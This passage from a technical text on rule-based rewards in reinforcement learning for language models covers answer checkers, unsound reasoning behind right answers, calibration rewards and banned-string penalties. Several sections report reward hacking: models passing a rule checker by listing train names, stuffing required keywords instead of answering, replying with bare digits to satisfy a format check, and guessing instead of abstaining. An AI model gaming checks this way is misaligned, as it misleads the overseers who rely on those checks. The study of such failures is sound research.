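The reference must also be correct. No checker can make up for a wrong one, because even a rechecking model compares the answer with the same reference. Suppose the answer key for the pen question contained 36, the price without the discount. The four rollouts that forgot the discount would each get an advantage of +1, the rest, including the two correct ones, would each get −1, and training would teach the model to ignore discounts. When Xu and colleagues checked their rejected answers, they found three questions with wrong references. In another study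 that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers used a model's wrong answers as deliberately false labels, but 16.4% of these labels were actually correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

When an answer is a phrase or a sentence, no list can cover every acceptable wording, so a designer needs either a model to recheck the answer or one of the similarity scores discussed later. Even with a perfect reference, exact matching checks only the text inside the box, not the reasoning before it.

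## What a correct final answer leaves unchecked

Even if an answer checker found every answer, recognised every equivalent form and compared it with a correct reference, the reward would still depend only on the final answer. Developers usually also want the reasoning to support the answer, the solution to hold for new cases of the same problem, and the model to indicate when it can't answer reliably.

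### Right answers from wrong derivations

For the pen question, a rollout might price ten pens at 30 dollars in total, add the other two at 1 dollar each, and end with "Answer: 32". It misprices two pens and ignores the discount, but the mistakes cancel, so the function returns 1. In the group of eight with two correct rollouts, this one gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a rollout that subtracted the discount properly, and the update makes all its steps more likely.

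Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such cases in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with an answer-only reward. Four annotators examined its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws behind right answers into six types:

| Flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 34 | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 |
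| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and claiming the result for all n |
| "Miracle step" | 21 | Writing x = 1003 after several confused steps that don't lead there |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming a triangle is equilateral when the largest one happens to be |
| Error that doesn't reach the answer | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

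Some of these flaws matter more than others. An engineer who needs a number may not mind an unstated condition, but the method of crossing out the sixes will fail on almost any other fraction.

To investigate where the right answers came from when the reasoning contained miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer directly, without reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. Guessing can't explain these rates, since 64 random guesses at an AIME answer between 0 and 999 would include the right one about 6% of the time. The researchers consider memorisation during pretraining a likely contributor. If so, the reward reinforces recalling an answer as much as working it out.

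### How common flawed reasoning is

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome-based rewards, to 146 competition problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds of review. Of the 146 final answers, 117 (80.1%) were correct, but only 58 solutions (39.7%) had sound reasoning throughout. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers had a sound derivation.

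The graders failed a solution for a single logical gap. Olympiad questions often ask for all objects with some property, and a model can find them by trying small cases without proving that there are no others. The graders counted that as a guess, though a user who wanted only the answer might be satisfied with it.

Other estimates are similar but have weaker evidence behind them. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that 51.8% of correct answers on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, came with invalid reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a rate of 50% to 69% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it relies on an automatic score, and the rate depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

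Stronger models do better, but they still reach some right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions that their small model had never answered correctly by sound reasoning in 32 attempts. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so these rates overstate how often such flaws occur in general.

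An answer-only reward also gives no credit for correct steps when the final answer is wrong, so a derivation with one mistake in its last line scores zero, the same as nonsense. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, solutions with wrong final answers from four of the models still contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate results in the reference solution.

### Does training on answers improve the reasoning?

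These figures describe finished models, so they don't show whether training caused the flaws, reduced them or had no effect on them. Higher accuracy doesn't show this either, because some models become more accurate even when trained with random rewards, as a later section explains.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect improvement. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compare the average advantage of sound and unsound reasoning. Let $p_{\text{sound}}$ be the share of rollouts that reason soundly, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $s$, the averages are

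$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_{\text{sound}})(\alpha-\beta)}{s}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_{\text{sound}}(\alpha-\beta)}{s}$$

When $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the update favours sound reasoning on average, even though the reward function does not evaluate it. This condition is easy to meet because a complete and correct derivation nearly always ends in the right answer.

A group of eight rollouts might contain two that reason soundly and are right, two that reason badly but are still right, and four that reason badly and are wrong. Here $p_{\text{sound}}$ is 0.25, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 1/3 and $s$ is 0.5. Sound reasoning gets +1 and unsound reasoning averages −0.33, but the two rollouts that reason badly and are right also get +1 each. Only the four wrong rollouts discourage bad reasoning. If training eliminates the wrong answers, every reward in the group is 1,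 the update is zero, and the remaining bad reasoning is not corrected.

When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. Earlier researchers had found that a base model often catches up with its trained version when K is large, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. In their main test of this idea, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and a judge model approved the reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for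 every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they were published after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no gain on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The judge had only 8 billion parameters, but the researchers ran it several times per solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

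Two smaller studies also found improvement. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that training on answers made the steps of GSM8K solutions more consistent with one another, but warns that locally consistent steps can still form an invalid argument. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics improved on logic benchmarks. The paper attributes this improvement to reasoning patterns that transfer.

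The contrary evidence comes mostly from small models and hard problems. Wen and colleagues' formula compares completed derivations, but a policy chooses an approach before it completes one, and a weak model may carry out the proper method so unreliably that skipping it earns more reward. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) tested models on questions about probabilities in causal models. Training significantly reduced derivation errors overall, but the 3-billion-parameter models learned to avoid the summation the questions require and often stated an answer without any calculation.

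Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied questions that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, accuracy never improved on 17% to 30% of these questions, even though the policy sampled correct answers to them during training. Guaranteeing one correct rollout in every group of eight did not help, nor did using groups of 64. A correct rollout in the group is therefore necessary for learning but not always enough.

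The reasoning behind those successes was poor. One problem is to find the volume of the region where $|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \le 8$ and all three coordinates are at least zero. The model described the region as a flat square, gave it corners with negative coordinates, calculated its area as 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and boxed 32, which is correct. An update that reinforces this reasoning gives the policy little that it can use on other problems. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind correct answers from 0 to 5. During training, the grades rose substantially on the hard problems that the model learned but stayed low on many of the others.

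*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports a broader test, covering 40 kinds of puzzle. It measures whether the final answer depends on the written reasoning and whether a third party could verify the answer from that reasoning. Training lowered the answer's dependence on the reasoning in 19 of the tasks and its verifiability in 17.

Together, these studies suggest that answer-only training improves reasoning when sound work is the most reliable way to reach the answer and the model can already produce it some of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) supports the second condition. Readers identified the step that decided whether a derivation succeeded, then looked for it in the base model's own attempts. On 26 problems that the base model already solved occasionally, its correct attempts used the step properly in 25 cases. Its wrong attempts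 also stated the step every time, but failed to carry it through in 17 cases. Training mostly made the model more reliable on these problems.

Enforcing sound reasoning directly requires a reward function that evaluates the reasoning, and no short program can do that for ordinary prose. Mang and colleagues instead trained a grader model to score each solution against a rubric written for the problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, and the share of 2024 AIME problems for which the policy found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) similarly rewards proofs with a trained verifier. Rewarding steps can also cause problems. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its steps frequently contradicted itself, while a mixture of step and answer rewards produced fewer severe errors.

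### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

For some tasks the answer is itself a rule, and a program can test it by running it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that such a test can accept an answer that contains no rule at all. Their models received descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and had to write a minimal logical rule that captures the pattern. A tiny version looks like this:

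```prolog
has_car(train0, car0).    has_car(train1, car1).
car_color(car0, red).     car_color(car1, green).
eastbound(train0).        westbound(train1).
```

A good answer is `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`, which means that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The checker runs the submitted program instead of comparing it with a reference text, because the same rule can be written in many ways. It confirms that the program labels every eastbound train, and no westbound one, "eastbound". The single line `eastbound(train0).` also passes because it labels both trains correctly, but it gives no rule for classifying a third.

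GPT-5-mini gave this kind of answer to one problem, listing ten trains by name. GPT-5 answered another with a list phrased as a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it contains one particular car, or another particular car, and so on.

To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, so that `train0` became `t1` and `car0` became `c1`, but left properties such as colour unchanged. They then ran the model's original answer on the renamed task. The red-car rule still works after the renaming, but a list of old names matches nothing, so they counted any answer that passed the original check and failed the renamed one as a shortcut.

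Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers of 250:

| Model | Hardest tier: solved with a genuine rule | Hardest tier: shortcuts | All 1,000 tasks: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
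| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

With the original check alone, GPT-5 nano would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hardest tier, although it had found a rule for 3%. OLMo-3 7B, three Ministral models and five other GPT models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts.

The table supports a weaker claim than Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Two OLMo models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the total, and the researchers are presuming how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B, did produce more shortcuts, but the difference is 13 tasks in 1,000. The paper also suggests that models may use extra computation to find shortcuts. Higher effort did lead GPT-5 mini to produce more of them, but it also raised the share of genuine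 rules in the hardest tier from 8% to 44%.

A training experiment gives better evidence about cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. They tracked both scores, each out of 10, in both runs. With the original check as the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

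A program can therefore enforce generality more easily than sound reasoning, provided the designer can generate equivalent tasks. But renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still list the full set of colours and lengths for each eastbound train, join the descriptions with "or", and pass both checks, because renaming doesn't change those properties. Testing the rule on trains that weren't in the prompt would expose this.

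### Why guessing pays

An answer-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing pays at any chance of success, however small. Now subtract a penalty $c$ for a wrong answer and leave abstention at 0. The expected reward for answering becomes

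$$p - c(1-p)$$

which is positive only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 1, answering pays above a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

In GRPO, the penalty changes the direction of the update for abstentions. Suppose that, in a group of eight, one rollout guesses right, three guess wrong and four abstain:

| Rollouts | Advantage without penalty | Advantage with penalty 1 |
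|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| 3 wrong | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| 4 abstaining | −0.38 | +0.38 |

Without the penalty, the update discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as it discourages a false answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same argument to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They trace these errors to pretraining, where some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear too rarely for a model to learn. They argue that the errors persist through later training because the field optimises models for tests that don't reward a model for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most. When they asked an open model for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong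 dates in three attempts.

They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This penalty is the formula above solved for $c$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A single model can then be cautious or bold depending on the question. The paper proposes this for evaluation and doesn't train a model with it, though the arithmetic applies equally to a training reward.

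If the penalty is used in training, the program must distinguish an abstention from a wrong answer, so the prompt has to prescribe the wording of an abstention. Checker errors also do more harm. If the checker rejects 10% of right answers, as some of those in the previous section did, a penalty of 9 means that a model gains nothing on average by answering, because even one that is always right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the model abstains in all eight rollouts, the rewards are equal and the update is zero, so a model that becomes too cautious on a question may never start answering it again.

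Another option is to include questions that have no answer and make "cannot be determined" the reference answer. Abstaining then counts as correct on those questions, but it still earns no reward when an answer exists and the model can't produce it.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models directly on unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench (2025). The models had difficulty abstaining when they should, and fine-tuning for reasoning often made this worse. This result agrees with the calculation, but it doesn't show that an answer-only reward is the cause, because reasoning fine-tuning involves more than that reward.

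### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and silence, a model can give its best answer along with a number for how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states, then

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model still earns the most on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if the model gives it 10% confidence, and −0.8 if the model gives it 100%.

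If the penalty were the logarithmic score, another common measure for forecasts, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

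Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
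|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answer-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answer and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the answer-only reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, as it would if the model claimed near-total certainty about every answer. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell during training, but only because the model was right more often.

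Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, accuracy was nearly the same with either reward (72.9% and 72.7%), but calibration error fell from 0.26 with the answer-only reward to 0.10 with both terms.

Part of the improvement came from the prompt, which told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but the reward mattered more. The same instruction reduced the answer-only model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Leaving the analysis out also cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113.

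The Brier reward is still rule-based because it needs only an answer checker and the model's stated confidence, not a judge model. Unlike a penalty for wrong answers, it doesn't teach the model to abstain, since any answer with some chance of being right earns slightly more than no answer. The developer therefore has to choose the confidence below which to withhold an answer. How well that threshold works depends on how accurate the stated confidences are. Outside the training data, an error of 0.21 is still large, and when the model gave several mutually exclusive answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

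## Banned-token and banned-character penalties

A banned-string penalty lowers the reward when an output contains a string the developer has ruled out, such as a comma in a field of a comma-separated file, a competitor's name in an advertisement, or a word that a publisher's style guide forbids. If the developer cares only about the string, a program can detect it with certainty, which it can't do for tone or sound reasoning. But the developer still has to define what counts as an occurrence, which is harder than it looks because a policy generates tokens rather than letters.

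### What counts as an occurrence

A developer can ban a character, a token, a word or a phrase, and these bans have different effects. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one usually consists of several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush et al., 2025), a study of overused phrases, gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokeniser may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" also rules out every other word that begins with that token.

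A ban on one token can also miss the intended word. A five-letter word such as "delve" can be split in 2⁴ = 16 ways, counting the whole word, and the policy can produce any version whose pieces are all in its vocabulary. The capitalized form and the form after a space usually have separate tokens too. A reward function should therefore search the decoded text instead of the token IDs.

Searching the text requires decisions about capital letters, word boundaries, inflected forms and Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A reasonable matcher might look like this:

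```python
import re, unicodedata

def count_matches(text, word):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text).casefold()
    return len(re.findall(rf"\b{re.escape(word)}\b", text))
```

The first line of the function handles characters that have more than one encoding. The "é" in "café" may be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent. The two versions look identical on screen but don't match as strings. Normalisation gives them the same form, and `casefold` removes differences between upper and lower case. The `\b` marks require a word boundary on each side of a match.

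Suppose a style guide bans "key" as an adjective meaning "important":

| Text | Should the ban apply? | Plain substring search | `count_matches` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a key factor` | yes | match | match |
| `Key factors` | yes | no match | match |
| `a monkey` | no | match | no match |
| `the front-door key` | no | match | match |
| `a _key_ factor` | yes | match | no match |
| `key` spelled with a Cyrillic "е" | yes | no match | no match |

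The function corrects two of the substring search's mistakes but adds another. It misses "key" when underscores mark the word as italic in Markdown, a common formatting language, because Python treats an underscore as part of a word and so finds no boundary before the "k". Both searches miss the word when it contains the Cyrillic letter, since normalisation doesn't merge letters from different alphabets. String processing can't distinguish "key" meaning "important" from the key to a front door.

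Inflections of a banned word need their own patterns. A substring search for "delve" finds "delves" and "delved" but not "delving", and a whole-word search finds none of the three. A ban on a single character can also match too much or too little. A ban on commas rejects "1,200 people", which the developer may not have intended, but accepts the Arabic comma, which is a different character.

### Three ways to charge for a violation

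The banned-string penalty defined at the start is all-or-nothing, so ten matches cost no more than one. A proportional penalty charges for every match. If $n(o)$ is the number of matches in an output, it is

$$R_{\text{count}}(o) = -\lambda\,n(o)$$

Consider eight rollouts of which four are clean, three contain the banned word once and one contains it five times. With no other reward in play, the two forms assign blame differently:

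| Rollouts | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 4 with no match | +1.00 | +0.63 |
| 3 with one match | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 with five matches | −1.00 | −2.53 |

The all-or-nothing form gives the same penalty for one match as for five. The proportional form concentrates the penalty on the rollout with the most matches, and rollouts with one match get zero advantage because the group's average is also one.

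Both forms penalize every token in the output, because GRPO gives all tokens in a rollout the same advantage. Over many groups, the effect on other tokens partly averages out, since they also appear in rollouts without the banned word, but anything that tends to accompany the banned word is discouraged along with it.

The third form puts the penalty on the offending tokens. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it against repetition in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with PPO and a length-dependent reward. In one set of runs, the penalty for a wrong answer fell from as much as 10 points for a short answer to almost nothing near the maximum length. On hard questions, the model began to lengthen its reasoning by repeating itself.

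Their remedy scans the output with a window of $N$ tokens. When the sequence in the window has occurred before, every token in it receives a penalty $P$. With $N = 3$ and each word counted as a token, "let us check let us check" is penalized only on its last three words. The runs just mentioned used $N = 40$ and $P = -0.05$, so a single repeat of a 40-token block subtracted 2 points in total, as much as the highest reward for a correct answer. With a window that long, a derivation seldom incurs a penalty for restating a short equation.

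In PPO, a reward at one token also affects the tokens before it, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step back. With $\gamma = 1$, a penalty reaches the start of the output undiminished. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a token 500 places earlier receives 61% of it, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ less than 1%. Yeo and colleagues gave the repetition penalty its own discount and kept the correctness reward at 1:

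| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

The researchers conclude that penalties work best when applied close to the offence. Their figures support a mild version of this: a discount factor of 0.999 gave the best score on three of the four benchmarks, but 0.99 was worse than no discount on three. The benefit of having the penalty at all was clearer, since it improved scores on these benchmarks and shortened the reasoning.

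Plain GRPO can't place blame this way, so a developer would have to add a separate term for individual tokens.

### When a penalty fails to deter

A penalty discourages a violation only if it costs more than the violation earns. Suppose a model explains calculations for text that will be read aloud, and the developer bans the equals sign. The model gets 80% of problems right when it writes equations and 55% when it doesn't, and a right answer is worth 1. With a penalty of 0.1, writing equations averages 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, still more than 0.55, so training favours the banned character. In general, if a violation raises the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the penalty must satisfy

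$$\lambda > p_1 - p_0$$

To stop the model from using equals signs on these problems, the penalty must be more than 0.25, but the gain from using them differs from prompt to prompt. A penalty of 0.4 would stop the model from using them here, but not on harder problems where they raise its success rate from 30% to 90%. The section on combining rules covers how to weigh a ban against other rewards.

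A proportional penalty also favours short outputs. If a model writes about six commas per hundred words and each comma lowers the reward by 0.01, a 100-word answer loses 0.06 and a 400-word answer loses 0.24, although the model punctuates both the same way. The all-or-nothing form has the same bias. If each word has a 0.5% chance of being banned, 61% of 100-word outputs contain no banned words, compared with 13% of 400-word outputs, and an empty output always passes. Dividing the count by the length removes the incentive to be brief but encourages padding, because a single match then lowers the reward only a quarter as much in a 400-word output as in a 100-word one.

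The third limit follows from GRPO's use of the group average. If all eight rollouts contain the banned word, the all-or-nothing penalty produces no update, however large $\lambda$ is. This is most likely with the habits a developer most wants to remove, such as a phrase that appears in nearly every output. A proportional penalty may still help. If two rollouts have one match, four have two and two have three, the advantages are +1.41, 0 and −1.41, and the policy can learn to use the phrase less often before any rollout omits it. If all eight have two matches, neither penalty has any effect.

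Requiring several rules at once makes clean rollouts even rarer. If a policy meets each of five independent constraints half the time, it meets all five in about 3% of rollouts, and about 22% of groups of eight contain a success. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to keep the learning signal from vanishing in such cases. It reports that its variant satisfied every constraint on about 20% of prompts with five constraints, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO.

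### Training on constraints stated in the prompt

A developer can ban the same word in all outputs, so that the policy stops using it. More often, the ban appears in the prompt and varies between prompts, so the policy has to learn to obey it. Including the ban in the prompt also makes it likely that some rollouts will avoid the banned word from the start of training.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of instruction following. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program can check, including forbidden words and a ban on commas. The same checks can serve as training rewards. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, researchers generated 14,000 prompts with constraints that Python functions can check, such as paragraph counts and forbidden words.

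The main question is whether the policy learns to follow constraints in general or only those it has practised. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 29 new types of constraint for training and 58 different ones for a test called IFBench. They attached several constraints to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 ordinary requests and trained with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, the share of constraints or prompts passed changed as follows:

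| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all types | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFEval, keyword constraints | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFBench, all types | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, word constraints | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, sentence constraints | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The IFEval constraint types were part of the training mixture, so only the IFBench rows show transfer to constraints the model had not been trained on. The gain on IFBench is large, but the model still fails more than half of the test. Training on more types of constraint, several at a time, improved results, and so did a wide range of values within each type. For example, a model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when the limit in the test was below 20.

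*VerIF* (2025) trained on only five types of constraint and reported clear improvement on most of the other types in IFEval. *MDP-GRPO* reported gains mainly in punctuation, format and length, where compliance came close to 100%. Compliance improved little for constraints on which language to write in, which suggests that such rewards are better at reducing errors on things a model can already do than at teaching it what it doesn't know.

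### Compliance at the expense of the answer

After this training, Pyatkin and colleagues' model fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares the quality of answers. Its scores fell much less in mathematics and general knowledge, by about one point on GSM8K and about two on MMLU.

In one case, the reward function checked whether the output met the prompt's constraints but not whether it answered the question. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned the price of flowers.

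Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the trade-off between compliance and answer quality in five training setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Sol on a ten-point scale, fell in all five setups, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0. Much larger models show the same weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with "No." and the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.00.

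Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a text that avoids a common letter or word usually reads less well than an unrestricted one, and the judge rated each reply against the request alone. But the difficulty of the constraint does not explain the repeated keywords or the five bare digits, because a capable writer could have answered both requests properly.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. An output that satisfied at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, which erased most of the improvement on constraints not used in training. *VerIF* also combined code checks with a judge model. Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 74.7%, even though a program can check every instruction in IFEval.

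Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF, needs no judge. It uses the frozen starting model to measure how probable each output is as a reply to the request without the constraints. A list of keywords is an improbable reply to a question about flowers. For an output $y$ of $|y|$ tokens and a request $x$, the measure is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Rewarding $\ell$ directly made the policy write predictable, repetitive text. The method therefore compares an output's $\ell$ with those of two replies from the starting model, one written with the constraints in the prompt and one without. An output that satisfies at least one constraint receives a bonus of 0.1 if its $\ell$ lies between those two values. An output more probable than the unconstrained reply receives no reward.

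With this reward, compliance rose from 27.0% to 34.6%, about 43% of the gain from the plain reward, and quality stayed at 4.6. On three further benchmarks that grade answers against written criteria, the CALIF models beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained on constraints alone did so in only 14. High compliance on checkable constraints is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions well in general.

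The damage can extend to unrelated abilities. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two base models on writing constraints and then tested them on AIME problems. The models increasingly answered straight away instead of working step by step, and they became less likely to solve a problem within either 4 or 32 attempts. Most of the change was in the first few tokens. After constraint training, the most likely first token was one that the base models had given an average probability of 1.9% and 0.4%. When the researchers controlled the opening, the chance of finding a solution changed with it, so the models had not simply lost the ability to reason.

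Later training on mathematics didn't fully repair this. After 20 steps, only 1.6% of prompts had both right and wrong rollouts, so GRPO had almost no training signal left. Each setup had a single training run. Pyatkin and colleagues may have seen a much smaller drop on GSM8K because they started from an instruction-tuned model.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* uses a language-consistency reward that is similar to a banned-token penalty. The reward is the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, so 180 English words and 20 Chinese ones score 0.9 when the target is English. Because it is a proportion, it doesn't favour shorter outputs, as a penalty on the number of words in other languages would. DeepSeek's researchers added it directly to the other rewards for both reasoning tasks and general requests.

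On problems that the policy has mastered, the language reward alone determines the update. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are right, four of them entirely in English and four with 10% Chinese. The accuracy rewards cancel, and dividing by the standard deviation turns the remaining difference of 0.1 into advantages of +1 and −1. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a difference of 0.1 mostly doesn't matter next to the reward of 1 for a right answer.

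The slight performance loss that DeepSeek's researchers reported was in coding, while mathematics results were about the same with and without the reward. The loss may be avoidable. According to *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), the developers of Magistral, another reasoning model, improved consistency with minimal loss by combining such a reward with a small amount of multilingual data.

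*LANG* (2026), a method for reasoning in many languages, gives an output a reward of 1 only if its reasoning and answer are both in the language of the question, the format is right and the answer is correct. The model therefore can't gain reward by switching languages to improve accuracy, but a correct solution in the wrong language earns the same as nonsense. All these rewards depend on a program that identifies the language. The easiest method is to check the script, as a study of Tibetan covered in the next section does, but this can't distinguish English from French.

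### Masking tokens instead of penalising them

A developer who controls how the model generates text can prevent a token from appearing at all. Before each token is drawn, the software sets the scores of the masked tokens to minus infinity. With $z_v$ as the model's score for token $v$ and $M$ as the set of masked tokens, the probabilities become

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \notin M} e^{z_u}} \quad \text{for } v \notin M, \qquad p(v) = 0 \quad \text{for } v \in M$$

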